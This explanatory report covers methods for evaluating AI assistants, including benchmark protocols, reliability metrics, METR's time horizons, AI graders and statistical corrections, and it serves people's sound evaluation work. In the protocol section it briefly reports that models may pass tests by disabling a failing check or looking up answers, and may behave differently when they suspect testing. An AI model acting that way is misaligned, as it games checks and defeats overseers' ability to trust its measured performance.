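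Open-ended work, such as a letter explaining why a claim was refused, can be done well in many ways. Evaluators can score it with a rubric, which sets out explicit criteria for each score. This takes expert time, and the result depends on the graders, whether they are people or AI models. But a rubric can reveal weaknesses that tests with checkable answers miss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

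In an open-world task, an agent does a real job in surroundings that the evaluator does not control. The office might ask an agent to help a volunteer claim a benefit from start to finish on the live website, where a form may time out or a letter may arrive late. This can show whether the agent copes with problems that no test writer thought of. It is slow and expensive, since someone has to watch every attempt and an error can have real consequences. An evaluator will probably manage only a few attempts, and the website may have changed before anyone can repeat them. It is easy to read too much into a single striking success or failure.

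The office might sensibly run a benchmark at every update, do rubric grading every month, and run a few open-world trials before letting the assistant do anything new, such as submitting forms.

### From a method to a protocol

Small decisions about prompts, settings and scoring can change a result, so evaluators should record them in a protocol before the main run. Two official documents explain how to do this for automated benchmarks. NIST AI 800-2, which covers evaluating language models and agents, came out as a draft in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The international network's July 2026 guidance builds on the draft and is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It leaves out agents, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses)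 and uplift studies (measuring how much a system helps people do something).

NIST's draft has three stages, and the network's guidance covers the first two in much the same order. Evaluators begin by setting an objective and selecting benchmarks. The network advises them to read some test items themselves and to check that the difficulty is right, since a test that every model passes, or every model fails, doesn't reveal differences between them.

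Evaluators next implement and run the test. The protocol fixes the items, the prompts, the model's settings, the number of attempts at each item and the scoring rule. Evaluators number each version of the code, try a small batch to catch faults, and keep full logs with the model version, the settings and the provider. They record the provider because two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Someone should then read transcripts, especially of failures and odd results. A model may have failed because it misread the required format, or succeeded by finding the answer online or disabling a check that it was failing. Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that they are being tested, and evaluators can't rule this out just because a model never mentions being tested.

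The last stage in NIST's draft is analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews each practice in this stage, including statistical analysis, sharing data and qualifying claims. The draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, but the comment recommends treating it as a prerequisite for evaluating safety. It cites a simulated customer service test in which transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in every model, which nobody could have learned from the success rates.

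### Elicitation and when to hold prompts constant

Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. Without it, a model may score badly because the instructions were ambiguous or because it refused a harmless question. But too much elicitation may fit the prompt so closely to the test items that the model would score lower on others.

To guard against this, the network recommends splitting the items into three sets with no overlap. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour on two to five items, tune their prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until they measure the final result. The network calls tuning and reporting on the same items one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

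The percentages are a rule of thumb and would work badly for the benefits office. If the office had 400 past questions and kept 100 for the final test, an assistant with an error share of 2% would make about two material errors in the test, too few to learn much from. With 2,000 questions, the office could tune on 300 and keep almost 1,700 for the test, on which the assistant would make about 34 errors.

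Whether to hold prompts constant depends on what the office wants to know. It should always score answers in the same way, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the grading. To find out whether an update has improved the assistant, it should also keep the questions and settings the same, except for whatever the update changed. If it is choosing between two suppliers' models, a single prompt may suit one and handicap the other, so the office should tune a prompt for each. It should put the same effort into both, since a model may otherwise score better only because its prompt was tuned more.

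The monthly error share needs neither kind of adjustment. The office should use the instructions the assistant runs on and the questions as claimants typed them, including misspellings. Testing with a better prompt would improve the figure, but it would no longer describe the assistant that claimants use.

### Consistency as a separate quantity

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the number of attempts also matters. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts. Given five attempts at a task, it has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.1⁵), but only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times (0.9⁵). Evaluators call these probabilities pass@5 and pass^5 respectively, and readers can be badly misled if a figure is reported without its label.

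Both figures rest on the assumption that attempts are independent and every task has the same 90% chance of success, which is often wrong. Another agent might handle nine kinds of claim perfectly and always fail on a tenth. If the ten kinds are equally common, it also succeeds on 90% of attempts, but it would succeed five times in a row on 90% of claims rather than 59%. The office could send the tenth kind to staff, whereas it would have to check every claim if the agent failed at random.

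Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference and several others. They defined twelve metrics in four groups, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks, which involve activities such as web browsing and file handling. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers who want refunds or booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

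Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was.

| Group | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, actions and cost | Low for outcomes in all models; agents chose similar actions but in a varying order |
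| Robustness | Success after tool faults, format changes and rewording, compared with normal success | Most models coped with faults and new formats; many still did worse after rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score of the agents' stated confidence | Calibration improved noticeably; discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents broke set rules, and how serious the violations were | The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare |

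Rabanser and colleagues average the first three groups into an overall score but exclude safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

An agent's outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of its runs on a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. The two 90% agents above would score 0.64 and 1, which gives the office the distinction it needs. With only five runs per task, the estimates are somewhat high. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2 rather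 than 0.

Rabanser and colleagues describe reliability as independent of capability, but this metric is not entirely independent of accuracy. An agent with 99% accuracy can't have a true score below 0.96, however its failures are distributed. High enough accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency, but the agents in the study were far less accurate than that. The researchers acknowledge that the study is limited to two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and that it relied on an AI model to judge safety violations.

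In their comment on AI 800-2, researchers from the same Princeton University group ask NIST to make reliability a design principle for all protocols. They are promoting their own framework, but their argument does not depend on its formulas. They point out that 90% accuracy may be enough when a person checks the output but not when nobody does, as with the benefits assistant, whose answers go directly to claimants.

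### METR's time horizon

A benchmark score of 70% is hard to interpret for anyone who hasn't seen the questions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed reporting an AI system's ability in units of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the four-step procedure.

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
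2. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve is *p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*, where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

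A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The human times come from professionals who were new to the project. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the odds on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

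Time horizons have grown exponentially, so analysts describe the trend by its doubling time. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. The report's full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

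One reason is that the models now complete too many of METR's tasks. To find the 50% point, METR also needs tasks that an agent fails, and it had few very long ones. Before the update, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For the long tasks, METR also relied more often on guesses about how long a person would need.

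Replacing those guesses with measured times is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Much of the work that people now want to know about, such as choosing a research direction, also has no answer that a program can check. METR's update therefore includes more open-ended tasks, but staff have to judge the results.

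Other analysts have tested how much the time horizon estimates depend on METR's choices. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

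*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, a possibility the paper did not test.

So the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon, at least for this kind of task. Extending it to ordinary work is riskier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from other benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the internal figures. METR didn't measure those horizons directly, so the gap doesn't show that it measured its tasks badly.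 But METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and agents do worse on messy ones. The benefits office could not use a model's time horizon to predict how often its assistant will get a housing rule wrong.

### Contamination and saturation

Contamination can inflate a benchmark score. Suppose an assistant would answer 70% of unfamiliar questions correctly, but 40 of the 200 questions in a test were in its training data and it gets all 40 right. It will score 76%, and nobody will be able to tell from the score alone that six points came from the leak. Training on questions in the same format can also raise a score, even if the test questions are new to the model.

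Evaluators can check for contamination by writing new questions of similar difficulty and seeing whether the score drops. They can also keep the questions or answers private, and turn off internet access where the task doesn't need it so that an agent can't look up the answers. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that generate new variations, with different field names or faults, instead of one fixed set.

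A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that they no longer separate the best models. If two assistants get 197 and 198 out of 200, the office has almost no reason to prefer either. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse, because a perfect assistant would score only 195 if five entries were wrong. They also distort other metrics. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, because confident, correct answers had been marked wrong, which made the agents look overconfident.

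Contamination makes a value too high, whereas saturation leaves it correct but not very informative. A saturated test can still be worth keeping to catch faults. If every earlier version of the benefits assistant scored at least 197 and the next one scores 180, the office learns within an afternoon that something is broken.

### NIST's hidden test data

NIST's AITE programme tries to deal with contamination by testing models on data their developers have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, entry is voluntary and open to any model that works with the programme's software interface and meets its evaluation criteria. NIST planned four phases, beginning with a limited number of outside models and tasks and later adding more datasets, applications and methods. It warned against reading too much into the early results because they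 come from so few tests.

When test questions are hidden, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Outside researchers found the errors in τ-bench. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the questions also have to be sent to those servers, so NIST may need to replace the questions regularly. Keeping them secret also doesn't prevent saturation.

The benefits office can get unseen questions more cheaply, because claimants send it 50,000 a month. A question sent this morning can't have been in the training data of a model released last year, although a very similar older question might have been.

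## Scoring outputs with people and with AI graders

Live questions have no answer key. If a claimant asks whether a daughter's summer job will reduce the family's housing payment, someone has to look up the rules and decide whether the assistant's reply contains a material error. Specialists can do this for a few hundred answers a month. To cover thousands, the office would need an AI grader and would have to find out how often that grader is wrong.

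### Writing a rubric and marking twice

At the benefits office, someone who knows the rules interprets them to determine the right answer. A rubric helps people interpret them the same way through questions that anyone can answer by checking the rules, such as "Does the answer give an appeal deadline, and was that deadline in force on the day?" The rubric should also include decisions on the awkward cases from earlier marking.

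*Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes a stricter kind of rubric from the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. It scores AI-written laboratory instructions from 0 to 10. Each level includes every requirement of the levels below it, and the grader stops at the first requirement that the instructions fail. Instructions that miss one early step might therefore score 2 even if the rest is excellent, so the institute also awards points for each separate item.

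Even with a good rubric, one person's verdicts may be idiosyncratic. The usual check is double marking, in which two people grade the same answers without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose specialists A and B double-mark 200 answers.

| | B finds an error | B finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds an error | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| A finds none | 8 | 172 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Suppose two people grade the same 200 answers, each flags 20 of them, and they agree on 184, or 92%. Most of the answers are fine, so even two people who each flagged 20 at random would be expected to agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula *κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)*, where *p_o* is the share of answers on which the two graders agree and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. In this example, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or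 0.56. Perfect agreement would give 1, and chance agreement would give 0.

Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 AI graders with human experts on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, and found that 85% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement probably explains only part of the gap, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure also leaves out the pairs that the experts called a tie.

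Cohen's kappa suits two fixed graders who sort answers into categories. For severity ratings, *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) recommends a weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which count ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. The paper proposes a minimum of 0.80 when the scores are used to decide whether to deploy a system, and 0.67 for exploratory work. These thresholds are conventions, but agreement between specialists A and B would fall below both.

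### When experts disagree for good reasons

Some of the 16 disagreements will be slips, which a third specialist can settle. Others will arise because a rule has more than one reasonable reading. Suppose claimants must report a new lodger "promptly", and the assistant tells one of them to do it within a month. Specialist A might pass this answer and specialist B might fail it. To tell slips from different readings, the office could give both specialists the same answers again some weeks later. A specialist who slipped will often change their verdict, whereas one who reads the rule differently will usually repeat it.

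A majority vote would produce a label for the lodger answer but hide the dispute. Dell and Rambachan treat remaining disagreement as a sign that the definition or the procedure may need refining. The office could ask its lawyers for a ruling and add it to the rubric. Until then, it could report two figures, perhaps 2.0% of answers with an agreed error and 2.6% with contested answers included.

No ruling will settle some questions, such as whether a reply to a bereaved claimant was kind enough. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, suggest that the quantity to measure may then have to be a distribution of human judgments. For example, the office might report the share of graders who objected to each reply.

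Even experts can disagree when they score outputs. Caban cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated AI responses about mental health, and their agreement was between 0.087 and 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Caban concludes that the concept they were rating was too vague to measure reliably, and that nobody should lower the threshold for acceptable agreement to make it pass. That is probably the right rule for measurement, though psychiatrists may also hold different clinical views that a rubric wouldn't resolve.

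### How an AI grader works

A typical AI grader is a language model prompted with the question, the answer, the rubric and often a reference, such as the relevant rule. The model writes a short explanation ending in a verdict, which a program then extracts. The grader can mark one answer at a time or choose the better of two. A newer kind of grader, the typed decision model, gives a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found these models 37 times cheaper than language models from the same year.

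AI graders seem to do best when they can look up the answer. Caban and three AI models from different families each classified 55 papers on evaluation. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.834 on which agreement statistic a paper reported, but 0.536 on whether that statistic suited the study. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations the models gave as evidence did not appear in the papers. The office would therefore benefit from splitting "Is there a material error?" into smaller questions about dates, amounts and eligibility.

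Experts regraded a small sample of the laboratory instructions that the UK institute's AI grader had passed, and marked down more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the AI grader had accepted a generic description of the DNA carrier for a new gene when the rubric required its name. Pencharz and colleagues point out that experts who find such a gap can either drop the requirement or state in the rubric that a generic description fails. The US research organisation RAND reports average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points for its own rubric graders, though the best of them did as well as a small group of non-experts at a tiny fraction of the cost.

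### Position, length, tone and self-preference

A grader that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so a fair grader would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate differed from half by 0.2 percentage points, and Qwen 3 8B's by 19.2. Qwen gave almost the same verdicts when it saw the same prompts again, so it would have scored very well on a test of consistency alone. By October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues had found that swapping the answers hardly affected that year's language models but did affect all eight typed decision models they tested. The benefits office can avoid the problem by marking answers one at a time.

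The evidence is mixed on whether AI graders favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 graders. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of five models favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found them more vulnerable to padding than to position. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because a grader that rewards padding on some questions and punishes it on others could also show a correlation near zero.

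Tone had the largest effect in Lukassen and colleagues' tests. Rewriting the better of two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. But the two answers were equally correct and differed only in clarity and coherence, and some people might also prefer a plain explanation of a maths problem to an angry one.

Self-preference means that a model favours its own outputs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the effect at 10–25%, a range compiled from other work. *MM-JudgeBias* also found self-preference, but in *Judging the Judges* graders did not consistently prefer outputs from their own model family. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a label attributing an answer to the grader itself or to another model biases the verdict. The office should remove such labels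 and choose a grader from a different model family than its assistant.

Adding more AI graders does only a limited amount to reduce grading errors. Dell and Rambachan note that leading models have similar designs and overlapping training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In one comparison that Caban cites, a panel of three models agreed with human verdicts less (kappa 0.43) than a single GPT-4o-mini did (0.57). Two people agreed with each other more closely (0.84).

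### Whether AI graders can stand in for people

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers adopted AI graders too quickly. They question four assumptions: that AI graders are a good proxy for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they save money.

Their case against the first assumption is the most troublesome. Researchers usually validate an AI grader by showing that its scores correlate with human scores, but the human scores may be poor measures themselves. Their example is SummEval, a set of news summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored each from 1 to 5. Later papers had AI graders rate fluency on scales of 1–3, 1–10 or 1–100. Some gave the graders a new definition of fluency and others gave none. Given these differences,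 a high correlation would be weak evidence that the human and AI scores measured the same thing.

Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that AI graders apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and that they mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance.

A practical reply to the second objection is that an AI grader with known error rates can still be useful, just as a thermometer that always reads two degrees high is useful to someone who knows about the error. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the international network's guidance, tells evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. The office can use the results to correct the AI grader's figure.

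This doesn't answer the first objection. If the specialists misread a rule, the correction will reproduce their error. The office is better placed than the fluency researchers because it can check its specialists' readings against the law.

### Correcting the flagged rate

The correction needs two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of materially wrong answers that the AI grader flags, which is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. If *θ* is the true error rate, correct flags make up *θ* × sensitivity of all answers, and false flags make up (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity). The flagged rate is the sum of the two:

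flagged rate = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in *θ* gives

flagged rate = *θ* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and solving for *θ* gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The grader must do better than chance, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) expresses as a true positive rate above the false positive rate. Otherwise the formula's denominator is zero or negative.

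Suppose an AI grader marks 5,000 live answers and flags 12% of them as wrong. Specialists tested the grader on 200 answers known to be wrong and 200 known to be sound, and found a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected estimate of the share of wrong answers is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%.

The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, is about 2.0 percentage points. Lee and colleagues give the variance, its square, as

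[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

where *p* is the flagged rate, *n* is the number of live answers, *Se* and *Sp* are the sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of wrong and sound answers that the specialists checked. About 91% of the variance comes from the human-checked answers, mostly from the uncertainty in specificity. Running the AI grader on all 50,000 of the month's answers would reduce the standard error only to 1.9 points. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the human checks according to a small pilot. Here their rule would give about 314 sound answers and 86 wrong ones, and a standard error of 1.7 points.

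To find 200 wrong answers for checking the AI grader, specialists would have to mark about 2,100 random answers if the true error rate is 9.3%. The office might use old complaints instead, but errors that claimants noticed may also be easier for the grader to detect. If the grader's sensitivity on ordinary errors were 0.60, the 12% of answers it flagged would correspond to a true error rate of 12.7%. Taking known errors only from answers the grader had flagged would be worse, because its measured sensitivity would then be 100%.

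### Most flags can be false when errors are rare

The same AI grader's list of flagged answers would vary greatly with the true error rate. The table shows the expected results for 5,000 answers.

| True error rate | Wrong answers | Wrong answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 40 | 248 | 86% |
| 9.3% | 467 | 373 | 227 | 38% |

At a true rate of 1%, the raw flagged rate would be 5.75%, nearly six times the true rate. An assistant that never made a mistake would still have 5% of its answers flagged. In a month with few errors, the flagged rate could fall below 5% by chance. The formula would then give a negative error rate, which the office should report as zero with a range above it.

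The flags are still useful. Specialists who read all 288 flagged answers would find 40 errors and could warn the claimants affected, whereas 288 answers picked at random would contain about three errors.

With these error rates, a true difference of 4 points between two versions of the assistant would appear as a difference of 3 points in their flagged rates. This assumes the AI grader is equally accurate on both versions, which may be false if one writes longer or warmer replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify using one set of human checks for several models.

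### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another correction in 2023, prediction-powered inference, which doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. The office has specialists also mark a random sample of the live answers, then adds the average difference between the human and AI verdicts to the AI grader's overall rate. Suppose the AI grader flags 48 of 400 sampled answers and the specialists find errors in 37. The difference is −11/400, or −2.75 points, so an overall rate of 12% is corrected to about 9.3%. If the grader wrongly flagged 18 of the 400 and missed 7 errors, the standard error is about 1.3 points.

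Dell and Rambachan explain that this method works however biased the AI grader is, because the office can measure the bias directly from the random sample. A poor grader only makes the estimate less precise. This method is the better one when the office can draw a fresh random sample every month.

The older formula is better when the human checks come from another month or from a specially built set. Suppose the true error rate jumps to 15% in April, when payment rates change, while the AI grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The grader will then flag 16.25% of answers. The older formula gives exactly 15%, but subtracting March's 2.75 points gives 13.5%. Lee and colleagues showed the same effect in simulations, but their result holds only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates as before. If the grader checks April's answers against last year's payment rates, its sensitivity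 will fall sharply, and only new human checks will help.

The office should also consider leaving the AI grader out of the headline figure. Specialists who marked 400 random answers could report an error rate with a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is lower than the 2.0 points from the older formula and close to the 1.3 points from prediction-powered inference. Lee and colleagues give a criterion for when the older formula beats human marking alone. At a true error rate of 9.3%, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 93% on both to meet it, even with unlimited live answers. At a true rate of 2%, it would need about 98%. They tested seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none met the criterion, though one did on an easier benchmark.

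### When one AI stage scores another

In some evaluations, one model writes the test questions, a second plays the claimant, and a third grades the conversation. Caban proposes that the validity of such an evaluation is at most the product of the validity of its stages: *V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃*, where the factors stand for the tasks, the simulated users and the grading. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 42% remains.

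The warning is sensible, but the formula is hard to defend as a measurement. Caban calls it a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem. Its factors are different kinds of quantity: *V₁* is based on a distance between two sets of tasks, *V₂* on a correlation and *V₃* on an agreement coefficient. Caban also could not calculate the total for any of the paper's five benchmark configurations. Four use fixed rules to score, so there is no second grader whose agreement could be measured, and the fifth has no published comparison between its AI grader and people. For τ-bench, the figure for tasks comes from airline bookings, while the figure for simulated users comes from retail.

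A grader can get the overall error rate right even when some of its individual verdicts are wrong, because misses and false flags can cancel out. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong and a grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It correctly flags 16% of all answers and falsely flags another 4%, for a total of exactly 20%, although its kappa with the truth is only 0.75.

The arrangement of grading stages also affects error rates. Suppose a second AI grader with the same error rates reviews every flag from the first, and an answer counts as wrong only if both flag it. If their mistakes are independent, sensitivity falls to 0.64, but the share of sound answers flagged falls from 5% to 0.25%. At a true error rate of 1%, only 28% of the remaining flags would be false, compared with 86% before. If the two graders make identical mistakes, the results are the same as with the first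 grader alone.

The office does not have to guess which of these applies, because it can treat the chain of graders as a single instrument, compare the final verdicts with those of specialists, and use the resulting sensitivity and specificity in the correction. This would not detect a fault in the questions or the simulated claimants, because the graders could judge every conversation correctly even if the conversations were unlike real ones. In a study that Caban cites, an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The obvious way to check for such faults is to use a sample of real claimants' conversations.

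## Stating the result with its uncertainty

Another sample of claimants' questions would give a slightly different error share, so the office needs to report how far its figure could be from the true one. Suppose benefits specialists mark 400 test answers and find material errors in 40 of them, or 10%. The standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the error share and *n* is the number of answers. Here it is the square root of 0.09/400, or 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 10%, from about 7% to 13%. If the test questions resemble the ones that claimants send, this range corresponds to between 3,500 and 6,500 materially wrong answers a month.

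The 95% describes the method, not this particular interval. If the office drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers, and an interval of one percentage point on each side would take about 3,460 answers.

The formula works badly when samples are small or errors are rare. With one error in 40 answers, it gives an interval from −2.3% to 7.3%, even though the share of errors can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of thousands of small evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a different formula that never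 goes below 0% or above 100%. For one error in 40, the Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 12.9%. For 40 errors in 400, it runs from 7.4% to 13.3%, which is close to what the first formula gives.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for a single error share measured on 15 to 100 items. The paper advises against the bootstrap at these sizes. This popular method resamples the test results many times to see how much the average varies, and it was overconfident in nearly all of Arawjo's simulations.

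### Questions that come in groups

The calculation so far treats the 400 answers as independent. But suppose staff wrote the test by choosing 80 benefit rules and writing five questions about each. If the assistant's documents contain an old version of a rule, the assistant will probably get several of the five questions about it wrong, so the fifth answer adds less information than the first.

Statisticians describe this similarity by the within-group correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if answers in a group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always match. For groups of *m* questions, the variance is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error increases by the square root of this, from 1.5 to 2.2 points, and the interval widens to about 5.6–14.4%. The 400 answers the office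 marked are as informative as about 182 independent ones.

Allowing for groups of related questions affects the standard error much more on some tests than on others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors with and without this allowance on tests of Anthropic's models. The allowance tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but added only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

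*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that an ordinary confidence interval can be too narrow when many test problems come from the same source. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school maths problems generated from templates by changing names and numbers. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, where concentrating 40 tasks in two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

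A test with very few groups can't show how much groups differ. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from earlier results. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems were usually enough to predict the extra spread for a typical new one, although individual systems varied. The benefits office could do the same with the previous year's marked answers.

Groups add uncertainty only if another test would contain different groups. Qiu shows this with MATH-500, a maths test that covers several subjects at five levels of difficulty. Ordinary intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when each draw included only some combinations of subject and level, and 99% of the time when every draw had the same mix. So if the office's 80 rules were the only ones, and every test covered them equally, differences between rules would not widen the interval.

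### These questions or questions like them

Setting the groups aside, a second test might also give a different figure because the assistant may answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. In the example, the variance of a single verdict is 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.09. Suppose repeated runs show that 0.06 of this comes from differences in difficulty between questions and 0.03 from variation between runs on the same question.

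How much each part matters depends on what the office wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is how well the system would do on all the questions that could have been in the test. The same distinction applies to error shares.

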